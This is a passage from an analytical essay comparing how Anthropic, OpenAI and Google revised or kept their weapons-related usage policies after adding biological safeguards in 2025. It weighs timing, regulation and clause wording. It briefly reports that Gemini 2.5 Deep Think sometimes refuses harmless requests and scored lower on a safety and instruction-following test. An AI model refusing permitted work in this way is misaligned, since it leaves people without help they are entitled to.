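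On the other view, enforcement depends on classifiers and the companies' general discretion, whatever the clause says. The biological cases mostly support this view. Classifiers stopped or weakened the two most worrying projects, the clause played little part, and the bans were based on the regional rules. OpenAI could remove such people under its general right to withhold access, however its weapons item was worded.

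This view depends heavily on where the customers were. All five biological cases involved customers who were hiding their location or using a reseller that hid it, so Anthropic had an easy reason to ban them. If a university in a supported country had openly planned the same bird flu experiments under its own name in May 2026, the regional rules would not have applied, and the weapons clause would have covered the work only if it was for a weapon. Anthropic could have blocked the answers, but it would have struggled to name a rule the university had broken, because no rule clearly covered such work until 12 November.

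The wording therefore matters most for honest customers doing alarming work, but none of the published cases involves such a customer. By early December 2026, Anthropic's new rules had been in force for just over three weeks and OpenAI's for about two.

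## Why the policies changed when they did

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies after switching on new biological safeguards. This order fits the common account that AI companies found their models dangerous in biology and then tightened their rules. Roth wrote in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* that the company had acted "in response to growing concerns about safety". But if the safeguards caused the rewrites, they should also explain the delay between the two and the wording of the new policies, and Google, which gave a similar warning in August 2025, should have rewritten its policy too.

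### The gaps in days

| Company | Model treated as high-risk | Days until the new policy was public | Days until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 85 | 116 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | At most 78 | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | At most 57 | 83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | No new policy by August 2026 | None |

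Lawyers can reasonably take two or three months to redraft a contract, so the gaps alone do not rule out a connection. But both companies saw the change coming. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, and OpenAI published its forecast about biology in June. Both had classifiers, monitoring and procedures for banning users ready on launch day. Either company could also have had a new weapons clause ready, since that takes far less work than a classifier, so they probably thought the old clause was good enough.

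The short gaps between model releases and policy changes are also weak evidence that the releases prompted the changes, because the companies released models so often. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, gpt-oss and GPT-5 within three weeks, so any policy it changed that autumn would have come soon after all three.

### The reasons the companies gave

In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that it updates its usage policy "each year". This roughly matches the record, as its main versions have taken effect about nine, fifteen and fourteen months apart. A new version was therefore due by the summer of 2025, whether or not Opus 4 had needed stronger safeguards. The regular schedule can explain the timing of the revision, but not the change to the weapons clause.

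Anthropic cited user feedback, changes to its products, regulation and its enforcement priorities as reasons for the 2025 update. It first addressed computer misuse. Its models had become much better at carrying out tasks on their own, and its March 2025 threat report had described malicious uses. It therefore added a section on hacking and a separate help article on how the policy applies to AI agents.

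Anthropic made no such connection for biology. It published its first cases of dangerous biological work on its platform in September 2026, a year after the new clause took effect. It seems unlikely that the company was trying to avoid drawing attention to biological weapons, because it had published long reports on them in May 2025.

The best support for a connection between the safeguards and the new policy is the opening of the 2025 post, where Anthropic wrote that the changes reflected "the growing capabilities and evolving usage" of its products. Those capabilities could include biology. But growing capabilities could also have led to both separately, since the progress that made Opus 4 better at virology also made it better at writing malware and acting as an agent.

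On its transparency page, Anthropic also describes the two documents as responding to different things, tying new safeguards to capability thresholds and usage-policy revisions to how people use its models. In a February 2026 review of its safety framework, Anthropic credited the framework with pushing it to develop classifiers for prompts and answers. It did not mention the usage policy among the framework's effects, although a rewritten clause may have seemed too minor to include.

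OpenAI has said even less about its reasons. In its changelog, it explains the October 2025 rewrite only as a move to one set of rules for all its products. The rewrite came nine months after the previous revision, while earlier revisions had come about a year apart. The launch of ChatGPT Agent may have hurried it, but if OpenAI simply wanted to merge its rules for developers and ordinary users, it had no reason to wait a full year.

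Consolidation explains well why OpenAI moved weapons into a list, but it explains the new wording less well, because OpenAI could have moved the old wording without adding "procurement" or "CBRNE".

### What the new laws asked for

Regulation is the only one of Anthropic's four reasons that outsiders can check against a public text. The EU's AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, thirteen days before Anthropic announced its new policy. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators and separate information for businesses that build on their models. The Act's annexes list the model's acceptable use policies among the contents of both.

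The EU duties require companies to document a usage policy but do not tell them what to forbid. On the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the duties, companies can link to their policy, attach a copy, or state that they have none. Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's January 2025 policy would both have been enough. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began and left its January policy in place.

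The Code covers weapons in its safety chapter, which requires companies to assess their most advanced models for four kinds of risk: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic responded to these rules with a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. It covers the same four areas, so the company seems to have put its legal work on weapons there and not in the usage policy.

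California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, came too late to explain much. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's new policy had taken effect and at most four days before OpenAI's became public. Both companies could have prepared for the bill while it was in the legislature, but the law mainly covers safety frameworks and reports on new models. Those reports must state any general restrictions on how people may use the model, but the company decides what those restrictions are. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after both companies had changed their policies.

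Regulation influenced other parts of the policies. The law firm Baker Donelson noted that both companies now emphasised human oversight of professional advice, and linked this to state laws such as a California act on AI-generated messages to patients, in force since January 2025. Two other rules closely follow the AI Act's list of banned practices, even in their exceptions and examples. OpenAI forbids inferring people's emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic forbids using biometric data to infer a list of traits that includes trade union membership. Neither company's 2025 weapons clause contains a phrase that can be traced to a law in this way.

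### A nuclear classifier in the same month

On 21 August 2025, six days after announcing the new policy, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and with US national laboratories. The classifier sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests, and Anthropic was already using it to look for misuse of Claude.

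The nuclear classifier is consistent with "enforcement priorities", one of the reasons Anthropic listed for the changes. The ASL-3 classifiers it introduced in May covered only biological weapons, but by August it could also detect nuclear questions automatically. A company about to enforce a rule may want the rule to name what it prohibits, which would explain why the 2025 clause lists more kinds of weapon than the ASL-3 classifiers covered.

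The wording only modestly supports this explanation. The 2025 clause refers to nuclear weapons only with the word "nuclear", although Anthropic had worked with the agency since 2024 and had the expertise to be more specific. Anthropic added fissile material, enrichment and device design to the clause in 2026, more than a year after announcing the classifier. The old clause already covered nuclear bombs, so Anthropic could have enforced it without changing the wording.

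### Google's alarm over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google faced a similar decision the same summer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a model that considers several hypotheses at once before answering. The company ran its full set of safety tests because Deep Think differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models.

Google's threshold at the time differed somewhat from its current one. A model reached CBRN uplift level 1 if it could significantly help a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols, leading to "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Google judged the increase against what the same actor could do without generative AI.

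| Test | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Three outside sets on virology, laboratory biology, and biology and chemistry related to weapons | Higher scores than any earlier Gemini model on all of them |
| Open questions | Specialists judged answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, at levels from layperson to experienced scientist | Often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before, but did not carry a user through every difficult step |
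| Work with experts | Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model | Substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack |
| Outside testing | Independent groups used their own methods and also tested chemistry | Specific and sometimes usable help, with errors that only an expert would notice |

Google based its decision mainly on the work with experts and the model's general abilities. It asked the fifteen experts how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time the model would save. Their answers were opinions, and they disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI. Anthropic's uplift trial measured what people produced, though in groups of only eight to ten. Google did not publish the experts' estimates or the attack scenarios, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was.

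Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. In the meantime, it took what it called a "precautionary approach", much as Anthropic and OpenAI had.

The safeguards were also similar. Google and outside specialists identified the hardest steps of an attack, and Google set up the model and the systems around it to withhold help with those steps. Per-user limits on use of the model make it slower to collect information piece by piece. After a conversation, automated monitoring passes suspicious exchanges to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. In extreme cases of misuse, staff may close the account. Before the launch, Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the argument that these measures were sufficient. To protect the model's weights from theft, Google relied on its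 existing protections, which were at the second of RAND's five security levels.

Google acknowledged that Deep Think sometimes refuses harmless requests. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of whether a model follows instructions while staying safe. The test covers every subject, so it does not show how much of the drop, if any, came from the new CBRN safeguards.

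Google later revised its assessment of Deep Think. In November, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It also judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions, especially those on cloning DNA. Gemini 3 Pro's virology score was not significantly different from Deep Think's.

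This is partly because Google had changed the test. In September it had moved to a new version of its safety framework, which focuses on the extra harm a model would be expected to cause in the real world. Google described the new standard as better matched to real harm. It also had supporting evidence from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. But the reassuring result still depends partly on Google's own redefinition, and readers cannot tell how the model would have done under the old standard. Google kept its CBRN safeguards on as a precaution.

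### Google's unchanged policy

Google did not revise its general rules for AI users during this period. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is dated 17 December 2024, seven and a half months before the release of Deep Think, and copies saved in November 2025 and August 2026 still have that date. In the meantime, Google DeepMind revised its safety framework three times.

The policy does not mention weapons, but someone who asked Gemini for help with a biological attack would break at least three of its general rules, which forbid facilitating terrorism, violence and illegal activity. The policy also bans getting around safety filters, for instance by manipulating the model. These rules give Google enough grounds to close the account of anyone it catches. Like the other two companies, Google uses automated systems and human review to find breaches, according to a help page.

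The closest thing to a biological rule in Google's policy is the word "regulated". The 2023 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned instructions for making or getting "illegal substances, goods, or services", and in December 2024 Google changed "illegal" to "illegal or regulated". The change extends the rule to many dangerous pathogens and toxins, which are regulated but not illegal, since licensed laboratories may hold them. The rule probably doesn't restrict those laboratories, because Google gives it as an example of facilitating illegal activity. In the post announcing the revision, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said it had introduced no new policies and had not changed its enforcement. Like Anthropic in 2026, Google presented the revision as a clarification, though it may have forbidden something new.

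Google also added an exception in December 2024 that matters to the vaccine team. Google may allow a use that would otherwise break its policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2025 policy has a general exception for science. Google's exception is discretionary, though, and doesn't require the company to relax Gemini's filters, so a scientist who is within the rules may still get no answer.

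Google did change some of its rules in autumn 2025. On 13 October, 73 days after Deep Think came out, it revised a separate policy that businesses also agree to when they use its models through its cloud service (Google Cloud, 2025). The revision is unlikely to have been a response to Deep Think, because the policy covers cloud services in general and Google first offered the model to subscribers in its Gemini app.

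Google's case undermines the common account that a biological alarm normally leads a company to rewrite its rules. Google blocked answers, monitored conversations and was prepared to close accounts for CBRN misuse, but it did not rewrite its policy, which never mentions weapons.

A defender of the common account could argue that Google was less alarmed, since it placed Deep Think only at an early-warning level and stopped suspecting anything worse within about three months. That is a fair point, but OpenAI had no definitive evidence about its models either, and Google kept its safeguards in place after clearing the model. A better reply is that Google had only recently refreshed its policy and so was not yet due for another revision. But that reply attributes the difference between the companies to their schedules, which makes it an alternative to the common account.

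Three companies are also a very small sample, and the comparison does not cover Google's newest models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October 2026, includes sections on safeguards against chemical and biological harm and on a trusted access programme. The August copy of the policy predates the report, so it cannot show whether Google changed its rules for Gemini 4 Argon.

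### The words each explanation predicts

Each explanation also predicts which words the companies would change.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Anthropic's 2025 policy | OpenAI's October 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm about biology | Terms specific to pathogens, or to each company's own threshold | Partial fit: evading medical countermeasures | Poor fit: nothing specific to biology |
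| Computer misuse | New rules on hacking | Strong fit: a whole new section | Weak fit: one item among many |
| New laws | Phrases taken from statutes | Poor fit for weapons | Poor fit for weapons |
| Nuclear classifier | Detailed nuclear terms | Weak fit: one word | Not applicable |
| AI agents that act for users | Words for buying and operating things | Partial fit: "acquire" | Partial fit: "procurement" |
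| Merging and tidying | Existing rules regrouped and clarified | Partial fit | Strong fit, except for the new words |

Both weapons clauses cover the same list of weapons, which none of these explanations predicts. The American military has used the abbreviation CBRNE for this list of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosives. OpenAI used the abbreviation, while Anthropic's 2025 clause wrote the list out in full as "high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026).

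This list does not match either company's safety framework. Anthropic's threshold left out explosives, and OpenAI had stopped closely tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities six months before it named them in its usage policy. The EU's Code and SB 53 also leave out explosives. The companies therefore seem to have used a standard list from the security field, as they might when updating a general rule. OpenAI may also have looked at Anthropic's policy, which was public seven weeks before the earliest known copy of OpenAI's, but the dates are the only evidence of this.

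Both companies also added a word for obtaining weapons ("acquire" and "procurement") when their products were starting to carry out tasks for users as well as answer questions. Anthropic wrote in its August post that agents had created new risks, and OpenAI had just released a product that could place orders. Neither company has said that this is why it added the word, but the new products account for the additions better than the biological tests do, since those tests mostly measured whether a model could explain, plan or troubleshoot something.

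The strongest sign that concern about biological weapons influenced the policy is Anthropic's phrase about modifications "to evade detection or medical countermeasures", which fits diseases much better than bombs. Anthropic spent the months before Opus 4 studying how a person might get and use a biological weapon, and the 2025 clause covers similar steps, including precursors, acquisition and delivery. The specialists who did that work may well have suggested language for the policy. If so, the ASL-3 decision influenced some of Anthropic's wording, but this would not show that it prompted the revision or determined its date.

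OpenAI had similar material in the biological categories of its system cards that summer, but did not add it to its usage policy. The policy's only new biology-related term was an abbreviation, which OpenAI left unchanged in 2026.

Anthropic's 2026 policy is a better example of a rule written with biology in mind than the 2025 changes. Anthropic published its item on biological and chemical agents four months after releasing Claude Fable 5 and four weeks after reporting its five biological cases, although it did not mention the item when it explained the revision. Alarm about biology can therefore plausibly lead to a new rule within a few months.
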